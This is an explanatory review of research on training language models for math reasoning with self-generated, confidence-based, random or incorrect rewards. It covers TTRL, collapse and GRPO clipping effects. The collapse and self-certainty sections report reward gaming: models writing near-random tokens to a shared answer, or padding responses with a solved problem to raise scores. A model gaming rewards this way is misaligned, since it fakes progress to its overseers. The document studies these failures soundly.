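ICM finishes its search for labels before fine-tuning begins. Reinforcement learning can combine the two steps without an answer key. The model answers each question many times, the trainer treats the most common answer as correct, and the updated model supplies the labels for the next round. A related method, which also needs no answer key, instead rewards responses that the model wrote with high confidence.

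### Test-Time Reinforcement Learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, then tested them on the same questions. They call this Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL). For each question, the procedure is:

1. Sample 64 responses and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label, even if fewer than half of the responses give it.
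3. Keep 32 of the responses, and give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Update the model with GRPO, exactly as if the label had come from an answer key.

The table shows pass@1 in percent, before and after training, for three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The Math models had extra pretraining on mathematics. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

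| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |

TTRL also improved most of the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models that the researchers tried, generally by less.

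Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as fast on MATH-500 with TTRL as when rewarded for matching the correct answers to the same questions. Training on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others, so the model did more than settle on an answer to each test question.

Some of the gain probably reflects little improvement in mathematical ability. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, the model got 25.9% of the easiest questions right but 36.3% of those at the middle level, so something other than difficulty must have lowered its accuracy on the easiest ones. Its responses to them averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After TTRL, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. On the hardest level, accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

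### A worked example of sharpening

Suppose a model answers a question with A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. If A wins the vote, the update makes A more likely, which makes it more likely to win the next vote.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out where this leads. Let *p* be the probability of the winning answer and β the weight of the penalty for drifting from the current model. If the trainer kept the reward fixed and optimized fully, the new probability would be

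$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

The formula multiplies the winner's probability by a constant, then rescales all the probabilities so they still sum to one. A real update moves them only part of the way to that result. With a multiplier of 2, chosen for illustration, the probabilities change as follows.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
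| 1 | 0.571 | 0.250 | 0.179 |
| 3 | 0.842 | 0.092 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.9985 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

If A is right, the model goes from solving the question 40% of the time to almost always. If B is right, the model almost stops giving the correct answer, which it used to give about one time in three. The chance of it producing B at least once in 64 attempts is then only about 5%.

On a test of ten such questions, with A right on six and B right on four, training raises pass@1 from 38% to 60%. Pass@64 falls from practically 100% to about 62%. It starts that high because 64 attempts almost always include both A and B before training. Despite the higher pass@1, the model can't solve any question that it couldn't sometimes solve before. More training couldn't change that, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

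He and colleagues prove that an answer's probability approaches 1 as long as it keeps winning the vote. When two answers are almost equally likely, the same one may not keep winning. For the model in the example, A wins only about two-thirds of the votes when each vote uses 64 samples, so a few early wins for B could make training favor B instead.

To see sharpening on real questions, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low entropy instead of a vote. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in its original most likely answer.

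### What the example leaves out

The example treats each question separately, but every update changes weights that the model uses for all questions. If sharpening each question were the whole story, a trained model's single-answer score could not exceed the base model's majority-vote score. TTRL beat that limit. He and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% after TTRL, while a majority vote over 1,024 responses from the base model scored 50.8%. (They give the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores for both of their models match the AMC scores in the original TTRL paper, so it was probably AMC.)

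A model can beat the majority vote without gaining a new ability. On a question where B is right, the base model already answers B 35% of the time, and training on other questions could make B its most common answer. Only a comparison with the base model's pass@k could show whether the ability is new.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training on other questions can help a model on questions where its own vote is wrong. They measured how each response would change a model's weights. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own votes accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong votes on different questions pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely canceled out, while rewards for correct answers pushed them in a shared direction. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote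 was wrong on 76 questions, but the researchers estimate that the whole update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those questions.

Even so, most of the benefit in their training runs looked like sharpening. After 20 updates with majority-vote rewards, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 percentage points, but the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses had risen by only 2.6 points. With correct answers as the reward, the gains were 26.2 and 9.9 points. Rewarding correct answers instead of majority votes therefore added little to single-answer accuracy but considerably more to how often the model's most common answer was right.

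### Confidence as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, replaced the vote with self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens with probabilities *p* at one position, it is

$$-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log\,(V p_j)$$

and a response's reward is the average over its positions. With a vocabulary of just two tokens, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.51. GRPO then favors the responses with the highest self-certainty in each group.

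Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 7,500 problems from MATH. Its MATH-500 score rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, while training with either correct answers or majority votes raised it to 63.6%. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, self-certainty raised the score from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas training on correct math answers lowered it to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to rewarding the whole response instead of only its final answer.

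Low entropy can serve as a similar reward. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, rewarded 7B models for low entropy on 35,000 unlabeled math questions and 25,000 unlabeled coding questions. On most tasks, the results were competitive with reinforcement learning on labeled data. They also lowered entropy without training, by adjusting the output probabilities as the model generated each token. This helped most on difficult tasks, such as scientific coding. These gains are unusually direct evidence of elicitation, because a method that never changes the weights can't have taught the model anything.

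*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains from training on one unlabeled example for about ten updates. The researchers had pretrained the 7B model themselves on strictly decontaminated data, so memorized benchmark answers are unlikely to explain the gains.

The larger gains warrant caution for several reasons. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop training, which breaks Mao and colleagues' condition that every decision be made without the answer key. They also cite earlier work in which rewarding high entropy raised scores for a while before the model collapsed, so an early gain doesn't establish that added confidence was the cause. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models scored at or near zero before training because they often failed to follow instructions, which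 made their improvement look especially large.

Rewarding confidence also works only when confident answers are more likely to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues found no improvement when Qwen2.5 had to reason about individual people's values, a task where confident answers are no more likely to be good.

### Collapse

Longer training on these rewards can destroy the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a set of 17,398 math problems. At first, accuracy on three other tests rose as fast as it did when the rewards were based on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about twice the base model's score, then fell steeply while the reward rose sharply. The model had started writing nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question,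 which earns the full reward because identical answers always agree.

Sharpening alone wouldn't cause such a collapse, because each question would keep its own preferred answer and the score would end up near the base model's majority-vote accuracy. The proof in He et al. assumes that the winning answer to a question never changes, but in a collapse it does. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, it can learn a single answer that wins every vote.

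He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base: majority vote, self-certainty, two measures of entropy, and the probability of the whole response. The probability reward led to very short responses, because every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. The entropy rewards led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Models trained with majority vote or self-certainty declined more slowly. Even with the most stable settings they found, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates.

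A collapsed model may keep much of its ability. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models that collapsed under majority voting did about as well as before on coding and general knowledge, and that their reasoning stayed largely intact up to the final answer. Models that collapsed under confidence or entropy rewards got worse on those tasks too.

### What predicts when it comes

With 32 or 128 training questions, He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 updates, but with 512 or more the model collapsed. This helps explain why TTRL was stable on benchmarks as small as AIME 2024, which has 30 questions. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, when the set is small, the model soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given question. All the advantages are then zero, so learning stops before the model finds a single answer that earns the reward on every question.

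In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the base model's majority answer was wrong. Training on these questions still improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC. Almost all the labels were false, so correct labels can't explain the gain.

Easier questions also delay collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the third of DAPO where the base model's responses agreed most, a selection that requires no answer key, and the model kept improving over three passes through the data. Collapse came sooner with larger votes, even though they give more reliable labels. The team saw collapse within 180 updates with 32 responses per question and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. Larger votes seem to strengthen the push toward agreement.

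Shafayat and colleagues prevented collapse by generating all the labels with the base model before training. The same idea failed for self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues used the unchanged base model to score responses, the model being trained learned to raise its score by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer. Such padding earns no reward when answers are graded against fixed labels.

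How soon training collapses also depends on the base model. He et al. recorded the Model Collapse Step, the update at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agreed with the answer key. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 updates across seven models. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers, and the measure predicted those gains better than pass@k did. The researchers say the measure needs no correct answers, but their definition compares each reward with the one the answer key would have given.

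Results from seven models can show only a correlation, but Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of a cause in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* After they pretrained a Llama model further on mathematics and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning, it improved with self-generated rewards that had not worked before.

### Votes and coin flips

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe the strength of an imperfect reward with a single number:

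$$J = 1 - \Pr(\text{reward} \mid \text{wrong}) - \Pr(\text{no reward} \mid \text{right})$$

*J* is the average reward for right responses minus the average reward for wrong ones. If a coin flip decides the reward, *J* is zero no matter how biased the coin is, because right and wrong responses receive the same reward on average.

*J* is 1 for a question when the majority vote picks the right answer. If the vote picks a wrong answer, *J* is negative, and its size is the share of wrong responses that gave that answer. If B is right in the worked example, the vote for A gives a *J* of −0.40/0.65, or about −0.62. A wrong vote does less damage when the model's mistakes are scattered over many answers.

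Scattered mistakes also make the vote more likely to be right. A model that gives the right answer 20% of the time and each of forty wrong answers 2% of the time is usually wrong, but a vote over 64 responses will almost always pick the right answer. The vote carries information about correctness whenever the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. GPQA questions have only three wrong options each, so mistakes can't scatter much, which may be one reason TTRL helped so little there.

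On AIME 2024, the initial votes gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right label for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. A wrong response correctly earns 0 whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". The 92% overstates the quality of the signal, since every response that matches a wrong label is incorrectly rewarded with 1. But few responses matched a wrong label, because the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the base model's responses.

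Wilson and colleagues found the same contrast in the models' updates. Across five models, the average update from majority votes pointed in the same direction as the one from correct answers, within the margin of error, while random rewards gave no consistent direction. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random left the direction unchanged. When they reversed 20% according to response length, the cosine between the new direction and the original fell to 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match. Mistakes that follow a shared rule, such as a widespread misconception, could therefore do far more harm than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

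Shao, Li and colleagues tested five rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, including majority voting. The information in the votes could explain why majority voting worked, but not why random rewards also produced gains, since *J* is zero on every question for random rewards.

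## Random and incorrect rewards on Qwen2.5-Math

Shao and colleagues tested how little supervision reinforcement learning needs by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems several times, changing only the rule for giving rewards. The model's score rose under every rule, including one that gave rewards by coin flip and one that rewarded only incorrect answers. They released the study in June 2025, revised it in February 2026 and published it at ICML 2026.

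### Five rules for the reward

The researchers used GRPO with 16 responses to each question and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Each response earned 1 or 0 under one of five rules:

- The ground-truth reward is 1 if the final answer is correct.
- The majority-vote reward is 1 if the answer matches the one that the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training.
- The format reward is 1 if the response puts something inside `\boxed{}`, the command that the model's standard prompt tells it to use for the final answer. The content of the box doesn't matter.
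- The random reward is 1 with a probability of 0.5, whatever the response.
- The incorrect reward uses the same votes as the majority-vote reward, but only on questions where the vote was wrong. It is 1 if the answer matches that wrong label.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 12, but the model usually answers 9. Four responses would earn these rewards:

| Response | Ground truth | Majority vote | Format | Random (one possible draw) | Incorrect |
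|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, in a box | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, in a box | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, in a box | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No final answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority-vote and incorrect rewards are identical on this question. They differ only on questions where the majority vote was right, which the incorrect reward leaves out. Both use labels fixed before training, which prevented collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

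The rules also differ in Gupta and Joshi's measure *J*, the average reward for right responses minus the average for wrong ones. In the example, the format reward has a *J* of +0.33, because the right response and two of the three wrong ones earn it. The incorrect reward has a *J* of −0.33, and its *J* can never be positive because no right response earns it.

The incorrect reward also depends on the answer key, because the researchers needed the key to find the questions on which the vote was wrong. The random reward is therefore the better test of whether a model can improve without any information about correctness.

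### Gains on old and new problems

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. The table shows how many percentage points it gained.

| Reward | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| Format | +22.0 | +13.8 |

By the end of training, random rewards had produced almost three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, and incorrect rewards had produced more than four-fifths. The ranking of the rewards depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained with the format reward scored well above the one trained with random rewards, but its score then fell by eight points. Random rewards took longer to work. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with every reward, but with random rewards it started improving only after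 about 100 steps.

Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001 all eventually raised the MATH-500 score by 15 to 20 points. The model improved at 0.001 even though only about one question in each batch of 64 would have any rewarded response, and the rest would contribute nothing to the update. At a probability of zero, the model doesn't change.

On AIME 2024, ground-truth rewards added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage, and the other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

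On AIME, 4.5 points corresponds to between one and two questions. Shao and colleagues averaged over eight attempts and still warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful. But a drop from about 10 points to less than 5 is harder to dismiss, especially since it occurred with all the spurious rewards.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the 2025 questions are less like Qwen's pretraining data, so spurious rewards had less knowledge to elicit. The model may instead have memorized answers to the older problems. In both explanations the gain comes from the pretraining data, but only the first involves an ability to solve problems. As Gupta and Joshi write in their survey, benchmarks older than the model can make any reward look useful.

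### The same rewards on other models

The researchers repeated the experiment on eight more models. The table shows MATH-500 results for three of them, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B for comparison.

| Model | Score before training | Rewards that helped | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | All five | 13.8 to 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | All five | 16.4 to 34.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | Ground truth and majority vote | About 7 |
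| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | Ground truth | 15.5 |

The Llama and OLMo results are consistent with *J*, but the Qwen results are not. Llama improved only with rewards that carry a good deal of information about correctness, and several of the others lowered its score. OLMo gained nothing from majority voting, perhaps because the most common answer from a model that gets 9% of questions right is seldom correct.

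Models from the same family responded similarly, which Shao and colleagues attribute to similar pretraining data. They conjecture that larger models benefit more from random rewards because they retain more knowledge from pretraining.

OLMo models can benefit from random rewards in other settings. The large gains that Mao and colleagues found in some runs came from unfinished versions of an OLMo-2 model of the same size. They trained and tested it on computer-generated arithmetic problems instead of competition mathematics, so a reward that does nothing on one task may still work on another.

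Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL, the majority-vote method that trains on the test questions, on all ten models. It worked well on the Qwen models but on few of the others, whereas Zuo and colleagues had seen gains on most of their non-Qwen models. The two groups tested different sets of models. Shao and colleagues also kept the original settings instead of tuning them for each model, which may explain some of the failures.

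In the ICML version, Shao and colleagues conclude that a large gain on one model family may show only that training amplified a behavior the family already had. They recommend testing any new reward on several families and comparing it with a spurious one. By that standard, a 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B doesn't show that a new method works better than random rewards.

### Writing code without running it

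The researchers studied the model's habit of code reasoning most closely. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65.0% of its MATH-500 solutions, although it had no way to run the code. It also wrote out the program's predicted output.

In one question, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3). It wrote a short program that applies the distance formula and predicted the program's output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to the last digit. It then worked out the exact answer, 3√13.

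Such precision is unusual. In the 2025 Interconnects newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Lambert, a co-author of the study, compares Qwen with two other models on a similar example. Without running code, OpenAI's o3 got about eight decimal places right, while a 32B OLMo model went wrong at the fourth. Lambert suspects that Qwen's training data included questions with the same wording as the benchmark's but different numbers.

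Shao and colleagues tested this habit by altering a question about converting 999 to base six. The model wrote code for the original question but predicted the code's output as 4323 instead of 4343. When they changed the number to 1000, 998 or 100, it wrote similar code and got all three right. When they reworded the question as one about counting objects with only the digits 0 to 5, the model answered in prose instead, getting 999 and 998 right but 100 wrong.

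These are only a few examples, but they suggest that whether the model uses code depends on how a question is worded. The researchers conjecture that Qwen2.5-Math was pretrained on many solutions that use code, and that it writes code when a question resembles those in that data. If so, the model has a usable method that it fails to apply to some problems, which fits the definition of a latent ability quite well.

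Writing code went with better answers in the Math models but with worse ones in two others.

| Model | Solutions with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The first version of the paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the model's overall score. OLMo2-7B-SFT is OLMo2-7B after fine-tuning on instructions. Its last figure means little, because 2% of 500 solutions is only ten. The Llama Instruct models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the OLMo2-7B base model never wrote code.

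Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code more often as its accuracy rose during training. With most of the rewards, about 90% of its solutions contained code after the first 15 training steps. With random rewards, the share grew more slowly but reached 95.6%. With ground-truth rewards, it rose at first, then fell as the model got better at solving problems in prose. Shao and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the model learned something new from the correct answers.

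More frequent use of code can't alone explain the whole gain. If every solution had used code and been right 60.9% of the time, the model's score would have risen by 11.5 points, but random rewards raised it by 21.4. Either code works better on the questions the model had been answering in prose, or training also improved something else.

It is also unclear why random rewards would lead the model to use code more often. Shao and colleagues attribute this to the clipping rule in GRPO, which they think strengthens whatever a model already tends to do, but Chen and colleagues dispute that explanation.

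Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this idea well. It mostly answers with code and does worse when it does, so strengthening that habit should have lowered its score. With ground-truth, majority-vote and incorrect rewards, the model moved from code to prose and improved by 30.6 points on average. Format and random rewards didn't reduce its use of code in this way but still raised its score by at least 16 points, so some other change must have produced those gains. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports a similar difference for this model on logic puzzles, where ground-truth rewards made code less common but format and random rewards had no significant effect on its use.

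### Which questions improved

To see how much of the gain came from changing method, Shao and colleagues divided the 500 test questions into four groups. On some questions Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code both before and after training, on some it used prose both times, and on the rest it switched in one direction or the other. For each group *d*, they calculated its share of the total gain:

$$C_d = \frac{\text{correct in } d \text{ after} - \text{correct in } d \text{ before}}{\text{correct overall after} - \text{correct overall before}}$$

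With random rewards, the model switched from prose to code on 142 questions. It answered 34 of them correctly before training and 98 after 150 steps, a gain of 64. Its total number of correct answers rose from 247 to 325, a gain of 78, so the switch to code accounts for 82% of the total gain.

The figure averages 58.3% over the five rewards, which the researchers cite as evidence that much of the gain comes from eliciting the right strategy. It differs widely between rewards, according to the counts in the paper.

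| Reward | Switched from prose to code | Prose both times | Share of gain from the switch to code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 72 questions, 27.8% → 77.8% | 103 questions, 28.2% → 88.3% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 119 questions, 23.5% → 80.7% | 56 questions, 37.5% → 89.3% | 50% |
| Incorrect | 129 questions, 22.5% → 77.5% | 46 questions, 43.5% → 82.6% | 59% |
| Format | 152 questions, 23.7% → 78.3% | 23 questions, 56.5% → 91.3% | 75% |
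| Random | 142 questions, 23.9% → 69.0% | 33 questions, 45.5% → 93.9% | 82% |

The switch to code accounts for most of the gain from random rewards but only a quarter of the gain from correct answers, which suggests that the two kinds of training improve the score in partly different ways.

The table also contains evidence that code does not explain the whole gain. On questions where the model kept using prose, accuracy rose by 35 to 60 points, not much less than the 45 to 57 points on questions where it switched to code. Switching accounts for a large share of the total gain partly because the model switched on so many questions. Some of the groups that stayed in prose are small, and the model may have kept prose for questions that suited it. Still, its original prose solutions seem to have had a fault that training could fix without code.

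Repetition may be part of that fault. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math models repeat themselves more than Llama and OLMo models, and that solutions with code often don't have this problem. They trained with a reward that was 0 if a response contained any string more than ten times and 1 otherwise. This improved both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and AMC, but did little for the other models or made them worse. A model that stops repeating itself is more likely to reach a final answer, whether or not it writes Python.

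### Forcing, rewarding and forbidding code

Solutions with code might be more accurate only because the models use code on questions that are easy for them. Shao and colleagues therefore changed how often the models wrote code and measured the effect on accuracy.

Making every response begin with the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points to 64.4%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's by 24.2 points to 60.4%. This didn't change the models' weights, so they could already reach these scores without further training. For the 7B model, the gain was about 70% as large as the gain from training on random rewards.

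The same sentence lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by 21.6 points, from 36.8% to 15.2%. OLMo2-7B, which started with a very low score, fell by only 1.2 points. So telling a model to use Python helps only if the model has learned to reason well in Python.

However, the forced opening may do more than change the method. Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92.2% of its solutions, and 39.9% of those were correct. Forcing the rest to use code should have lowered its score by a few points at most, but the score fell from 41.6% to 22.2%. The opening sentence itself must have disrupted its answers, and it may have disrupted Llama's too. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain is also ambiguous, because other changes to the prompt, even irrelevant ones, raise its score too.

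In a second test, the researchers trained with a reward of 1 for any response that contained the word "python", whether or not the answer was correct. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses used code. The Qwen2.5-Math models made large gains, at least as large as those from the forced opening, while the other models improved little.

The third test discouraged code. The researchers combined an existing reward with a ban on the word "python", so that a response had to satisfy both conditions to earn anything. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B depended on the original reward:

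- With the format reward, the gain disappeared.
- With the incorrect reward, the gain on MATH-500 was as large as before. The gains on AMC and AIME were smaller but did not disappear.
- With the ground-truth reward, the model still improved.

The format result fits the code-reasoning account, but it has another possible explanation. As well as stopping the model from writing more code, the combined reward penalizes the 65% of solutions that already contained code, which were the better ones. The harm from penalizing them could have canceled out a benefit from tidier formatting.

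The incorrect-reward result is clearer because the model made its full MATH-500 gain while training discouraged code. A spurious reward can therefore work without making the model write more code. Shao and colleagues accept this and suggest that the reward also elicited other useful behaviors, such as less repetition.

The ban helped OLMo2-7B-SFT, which wrote code often and badly. The format and incorrect rewards lowered its score when used alone, but raised it by 8.9 and 5.5 points when combined with the ban. So a reward that gives no information about the right answers can help a model outside the Qwen family if it discourages a bad habit. But the researchers chose which habit to discourage after seeing which solutions were wrong, so their choice drew on some knowledge of the answers.

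They report no such test for random rewards. Adding the ban would make the reward depend on the content of the response, so it would no longer be random. The evidence that code explains the gain from random rewards is therefore the rise in code during training, the breakdown by question and the success of the other ways of eliciting code.

### Why wrong labels can help

Training on wrong labels produced a larger gain than training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues propose two reasons, both of which depend on where the labels came from. Each label was the model's most common answer to a question, so it was a plausible mistake rather than an arbitrary number.

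One reason is that many wrong answers come from mostly correct reasoning. In the base-six example, the model chose a sound method, wrote a program for it and got one digit of the output wrong. If 4323 had been its most common answer, the incorrect reward would have favored that response. The update applies to the whole response, so along with the wrong digit, which matters only on this question, it would strengthen a method that is useful on others.

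The other reason is that the incorrect reward works partly as a format reward. A response can match a label only if it gives a final answer the grader can read, so responses that trail off, repeat themselves or leave out the answer get no reward. This would explain why the gain on MATH-500 persisted despite the ban on code.

Shao and colleagues also note in talk slides that a few of the "wrong" labels were variants of the correct answer that the answer-extraction software had failed to recognize. For example, if the software treated 0.5 and 1/2 as different answers, the researchers could have classified a correct label as wrong.

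In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training data described in recent studies as 100% wrong contained correct labels. After they rechecked the data, models trained on truly wrong labels did 8–10% worse on math benchmarks than models trained on clean data. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the gap between incorrect and ground-truth rewards was only five points on MATH-500. Hidden correct labels could account for some of the gain from incorrect rewards in that experiment. But a model can do worse than one trained on clean data and still improve, so Zhu and Kang's result doesn't rule out a real benefit from wrong labels.

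The effect of a wrong label also depends on whether the model ever gives that answer, and *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) classifies labeling errors this way. If no response matches the label, the question has no effect on the model, but if some do, training pushes the model toward the mistake. Shao and colleagues' labels all match some of the model's responses, so they could do more damage than random numbers, but they could also reward useful reasoning.

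*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes a test with more arbitrary mistakes. The researchers altered correct answers by adding or subtracting a number up to ten, or by changing the sign. Training still worked well when 60% of the labels were wrong. With 90% wrong, the model did worse than after training on a single correct example, even though about 120 correct labels remained. The wrong labels seem to have interfered with learning from the correct ones.

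In Wilson and colleagues' account of majority voting, wrong votes largely cancel out, leaving the push from right ones. This can't fully explain the gain from incorrect rewards, which go only to wrong answers, apart from any right ones that the grader misread. If the effects of the specific wrong answers also cancel out, training reinforces whatever the rewarded responses have in common, such as a sensible method and a readable final answer. Random rewards don't favor even those features, because a coin flip is as likely to reward a response that trails off as one that finishes.

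## How a random reward can change a model at all

With a coin-flip reward, the average GRPO update should be zero. A response's advantage decides whether the update makes it more or less likely, and a fair coin gives every response the same chance of a positive advantage as of an equally large negative one. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[A\,\nabla\rho] = \mathbb{E}[A]\cdot\mathbb{E}[\nabla\rho] = 0$$

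where *A* is the advantage and ∇ρ is the change in the weights that would make a token more likely. The average of the product splits into two averages because the coin ignores what is in the response. The average advantage is zero because the advantages in each group add up to zero, so the argument also works for a biased coin. Yet random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points.

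Shao and colleagues point out that random rewards don't, on average, strengthen a model's right answers, even when the model is usually right and most of the rewards go to right answers. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right. On average, the coin rewards six right responses and two wrong ones, and leaves the same number of each unrewarded. GRPO makes the unrewarded responses less likely, so the increases and decreases in the probability of right answers cancel out.

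### How clipping can favor likely tokens

Shao and colleagues propose that the clipping rule breaks this symmetry. With the usual clip range of 0.2, an upward push on a token counts only while ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, is below 1.2, and a downward push counts only while ρ is above 0.8. Between these limits both kinds count, and under random rewards they cancel on average. Outside them, only one kind is left:

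$$\text{average push} = \begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

Here μ is the average contribution of the positive advantages, which is about 0.48 for groups of 16.

A token that had a probability of 0.9 when the model wrote the response has an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so upward pushes on this token always count. Downward pushes stop counting if its probability falls below 0.72, so the bias can only raise it. With this clip range, every token that started above about 0.83 has an upper limit it can't reach. Unlikely tokens are held back by their upper limit: one that started at 0.1 reaches it at 0.12, and beyond that point only downward pushes count.

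Less certain choices have limits too, but the likelier option still has more room to rise. If a single token decided whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code (65%) or prose (35%), the probability of code could rise by 13 percentage points in one batch before upward pushes had no further effect, compared with 7 points for prose.

The idea came from work with real rewards. The Interconnects post quotes the team that released the DAPO problem set, who had noticed that sampled responses to some questions were becoming nearly identical. They thought the upper limit caused this by making it hard to raise the probability of unlikely tokens, so they proposed loosening it.

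The lower limit works against this effect. If the token that started at 0.1 falls below 0.08, only upward pushes count, which protects it from disappearing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits with random rewards on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and with real rewards on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The upper limit made the models' output more concentrated, and the lower limit made it more varied. Even when both are set at 0.2, the upper limit may have more influence because it is proportionally closer. Going from 0.10 to 0.12 is a 20% rise, while going from 0.08 back to 0.10 is a 25% rise.

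Clipping never affects the first update on a batch, so making only one update per batch removes the bias it causes without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Training with and without clipping

In the main experiment, Shao and colleagues generated 1,024 responses at a time, 16 for each of 64 questions, and used 128 of them for each update. Clipping could act on seven of the eight updates in every step. They then removed its effect in three ways:

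- They deleted the clipping rule and kept the eight updates.
- They used all 1,024 responses for a single update.
- They generated only 128 responses at a time, which also left one update per batch.

With clipping, accuracy, the use of code and the average probability that the model gave to the tokens in its responses all rose. That probability stayed roughly constant without clipping, and none of the three ways of removing clipping produced a reliable improvement over 650 steps.

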